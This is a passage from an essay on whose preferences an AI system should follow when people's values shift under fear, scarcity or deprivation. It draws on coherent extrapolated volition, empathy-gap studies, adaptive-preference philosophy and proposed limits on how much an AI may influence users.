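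But he might have blamed himself just as much for leaving his daughter without medicine. Yudkowsky calls such conflicting wants "muddled". He says that if people's wants are too muddled or unpredictable, a newly built AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess. He also thought that extrapolated wishes should have more power to forbid than to command, especially when the extrapolation goes far beyond what people now understand. An AI following this rule would more readily stop the father from taking all six courses than make him give away medicine he already owned.

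Yudkowsky thought it was dangerous to let anyone act on what others would supposedly want, because people are bad at judging this and too fond of running others' lives "for their own good". A friend should therefore not go beyond what the father would readily agree to. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the proposal as suitable only for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it. The proposal therefore doesn't support letting an ordinary shopping assistant overrule a frightened father.

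Greater knowledge may replace a person's values instead of revealing them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a simulated grid. If enough education would turn the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, the scientist's wishes may not be what the hunter-gatherer wanted all along.

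### What calm people forget

The psychologist and economist George Loewenstein found what he called the hot–cold empathy gap, which is a problem for relying on calm judgement. People who are calm underestimate how much hunger, pain or fear will change what they want, while people already in those states wrongly expect to keep wanting what they want now.

In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack they would receive a week later. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy one.

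| | Hungry when choosing | Full when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Would receive it at a time of day when people are usually hungry | 78% | 56% |
| Would receive it at a time of day when people are usually full | 42% | 26% |

The workers made some allowance for how hungry they would be, but their hunger when they chose still affected what they picked for a week later.

The father may have made both mistakes. While he was afraid, he bought more medicine than he would want once the fear passed. Now that he is calm, he may be judging himself too harshly because he has forgotten how likely it seemed that his daughter would fall ill.

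In childbirth, what women want when calm can conflict with what they want in distress. Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked 18 women about pain relief at several points. A month before the birth and in early labour, they tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia. In active labour, their preferences shifted towards having it, and a month after the birth they had shifted back. Few people would refuse a woman pain relief because she had preferred to avoid it when she was not in pain.

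Brandt required the facts to be vivid, so he could answer that someone who has forgotten what fear is like is not fully informed. But imagining a dying child vividly enough may bring the fear back. The father may be unable to be both calm and fully informed, in which case the ideal judge the theory relies on can't exist.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) argues, as Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, that rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. On this view, the values the father holds when frightened and those he holds when calm would both count.

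Suppose taking six courses instead of one is worth −2 to the father by his values before the flood, 9 by his values during it and −4 by his values afterwards. With equal weights, the average is (−2 + 9 − 4)/3 = 1, so he should take all six. If his values after the flood get half the weight and the other two sets get a quarter each, the weighted average is −0.5 + 2.25 − 2 = −0.25, so he should take one.

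This approach fits how people often treat their past and future selves. They keep promises they no longer feel like keeping, and they save money for later. The approach also explains why neither fear nor regret should automatically take priority.

The answer depends on the weights, and the father's behaviour doesn't show what they should be. Weighting each self by how long it lasts would almost always override what people want in a crisis, because the fear lasts a week and the shame may last thirty years. The method also needs a common scale for comparing the selves' scores. The frightened father's score of 9 may mean that the medicine matters more than twice as much to him as to the ashamed father, or only that frightened people feel everything more strongly.

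### Values that belong to their conditions

One could also stop looking for the father's real values and say that he has one set in times of plenty and another in times of shortage. On this view, the values he holds when calm have no special status.

According to a LessWrong review of his book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the historian Ian Morris argues that a society's values follow from how it obtains energy, so that "each age gets the thought it needs". In his account, foragers resisted hierarchy and pressed successful hunters to share. Farming societies came to accept kings and forced labour because those that did outcompeted the rest. Industrial societies do better with democracy and more equal treatment of women.

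This theory can explain why farming societies on different continents had such similar values. It also implies that people in rich countries don't judge the hungry from a neutral position, since comfort has shaped their values too.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected that the values a society holds may not be the values it should hold, a distinction that Morris considered meaningless. Without that distinction, nobody can say that farming societies were wrong about slavery. According to Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the classicist Richard Seaford charged that Morris mistook the ideology of late capitalism for a law of nature by assuming that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change.

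Morris's theory also gives little direct support to the claim about the father. It describes competition between societies over many generations, whereas he changed within days. Other parents in the same flood presumably left medicine on the shelf, so the shortage alone did not determine what people valued. If each condition has its own values and none can correct another, he can't learn anything from his shame. He would also have no way to decide how much medicine to store for the next flood, because he must decide in one condition and live with the result in another.

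### Whether present-day values are a luxury

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that many modern values exist only because people are rich. He says wealth protects people from the consequences of false beliefs and of "non-adaptive values", meaning values that don't help them survive and reproduce. His main example is that rich people have far fewer children than they could afford.

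Hanson expects this period to end. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, but our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms, so growth must slow. Unless strong central controls prevent it, groups that choose to have many children will eventually grow faster than the economy, and most people will again live near subsistence.

He also suggests that humans evolved to put more into charity and morals in good times. Most possessions don't last long, so our ancestors could best prepare for bad times by gaining allies and a good reputation. This would explain generosity today, since the modern era has been a long stretch of good times by ancestral standards.

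The evidence on scarcity gives this explanation mixed support. Afghan farmers did less voluntary work in the lean season, as Hanson would expect, but they gave about as much in the dictator game as they did after the harvest. The Ik say that they share more when food is short. The father's most selfless act also came during a disaster, although it may have improved his reputation.

One reader of Hanson's essay replied that societies are likely to restrict births once population growth becomes a problem, particularly for those in charge. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can goodness compete?*, considers more generally whether good values can survive competition, and he distinguishes two dangers. One is an arms race, in which everyone would be better off holding back, so the parties have a reason to agree to it. The other is rivals he calls "locusts", who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible,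 and nobody can make such an agreement with them. Hanson's future is easier to avoid if it resembles an arms race.

Carlsmith also points out that power and goodness are different. Hanson could be right about which values will last without those values being worth having. The LessWrong reviewer of Morris's book suggests that values free from survival needs might be worth aiming for, but allows that some concern with survival may keep societies in touch with reality.

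The forecast also does not show that hardship reveals what people really value. The woman in the giving model could stop giving when her income fell and still care about her neighbour as much as before. Her generosity was a luxury only in the sense that she could not afford to act on it.

In *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson later writes that he had let the subject of delusions distract him and had not thought enough about how painful a return to stronger selection pressures might be. But he doesn't think present values must be preserved, and in *Earth* he accepts that evolution will change his descendants, including their values.

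### When people learn to want less

Unlike the father, who can compare the flood with the years before and after it, people who have always been poor have no such comparison to make. They may have stopped wanting what they can't get, and philosophers call preferences that adjust in this way adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from a deliberate decision to give up a hopeless wish.

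Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) describes a survey of widows and widowers about their health, taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Widows were an especially deprived group, but a relief agency that relied on these answers would have sent nearly all its doctors to the men.

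Giving people what they say they want can therefore keep them deprived. If the father's town had been short of medicine for twenty years, he might say he didn't need any, and a system that took him at his word would keep sending supplies to people who had learned to ask for more. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as the ability to be healthy, whether or not people ask for them. People would remain free not to use them.

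But an outsider who sets aside what poor people say treats them as unable to judge their own lives. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that deprived people usually haven't lost the ability to choose. A woman who eats last may want more food and still judge that she would lose her family's support if she asked for it. She may be making a sensible bargain with few options, even if she seems to have a low opinion of her own needs. Khader still thinks some preferences are bad for the people who hold them and would probably change in better conditions. She concludes that outsiders should work out with those people what needs to change.

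Adaptive preferences are hard to identify from behaviour. A man who never asks for medicine may have stopped wanting it, or he may know that the clinic has none. Restocking the clinic and telling him so would help show which is true, without anyone overruling him.

### Which changes an AI system should follow

AI researchers face the same disagreement when a user's preferences change. Keswani and colleagues, who studied the kidney decisions, would have a system follow "legitimate" changes, such as those from reflection, and ignore changes that come from tiredness.

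Existing methods each suit one kind of change. Some give more weight to a person's latest choices, which makes sense if the person has learned something. Others treat unusual choices as noise. In the father's case, a system using the first method would start stocking up on medicine during the flood, and a system using the second might ignore a real need if his daughter fell ill. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, to help tell the two kinds of change apart. Reasons can mislead too, as Fred's did when he said he wanted to protect others from Steve.

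Some people may not have settled views yet. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them more cases until their views settle. If people instead prefer to weigh each case afresh, a system could follow their current judgements and point out any inconsistencies.

The problem is harder when the system itself causes the change. *Constructive Alignment* proposes several limits on how an AI system may influence people. One compares a person's preferences with what they would have been under a baseline, such as no intervention. In simplified form, the rule is

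Σ |θₜ − θ⁰ₜ| ≤ B

where θₜ is the strength of a preference in week t with the system, θ⁰ₜ is its strength under the baseline, and B is the total influence allowed.

Suppose that without an assistant, the father's concern for his neighbours would be 5 out of 10 in each of four weeks. An assistant that encourages his suspicions lowers it to 3 each week, a total difference of 8 over the four weeks. An assistant that reminds him of his neighbours' needs raises it to 7, also a total difference of 8. If B is 5, the rule forbids both, because it measures how far a person's values move, not in which direction.

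A second limit, reflective endorsement, can distinguish between them. It depends on whether the person, looking back from a chosen date, would have preferred some readily available alternative. The father might be grateful for the reminders and resent the encouragement. But an assistant that had made him permanently suspicious would also meet this standard, because he would judge it with the suspicions it had given him. The result also depends on the date chosen, because he would have approved of the hoarding the day after he did it.

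A third limit is easier to apply. The system must not make people's factual errors worse, and may help correct them where the evidence is good. An assistant could tell the father when the next delivery was due, but it must not exaggerate the shortage to make him buy more. This rule covers only facts, so it doesn't determine what he owes his neighbours.

Preventing all influence would not solve the problem. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. That baseline would also preserve the low expectations of a man who had learned to live without medicine. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform people in ways they can't foresee, and warn that holding people to their current values may prevent such changes. They also cite an experiment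 in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Many people would welcome that influence, but that ability to persuade could spread false beliefs too.

Someone still has to decide which changes count as legitimate. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, discusses Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process instead of looking for the correct values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but argues that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

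The father's town could try this by agreeing before the next flood that each household may buy one course of antibiotics. He could vote for the limit while calm, knowing that he might want to break it when afraid. The town would not have to decide which of his wishes was the real one. But calm voters tend to underestimate fear, so they may set a limit that desperate parents will ignore. Including people who have recently been through a shortage in the decision could help prevent this.
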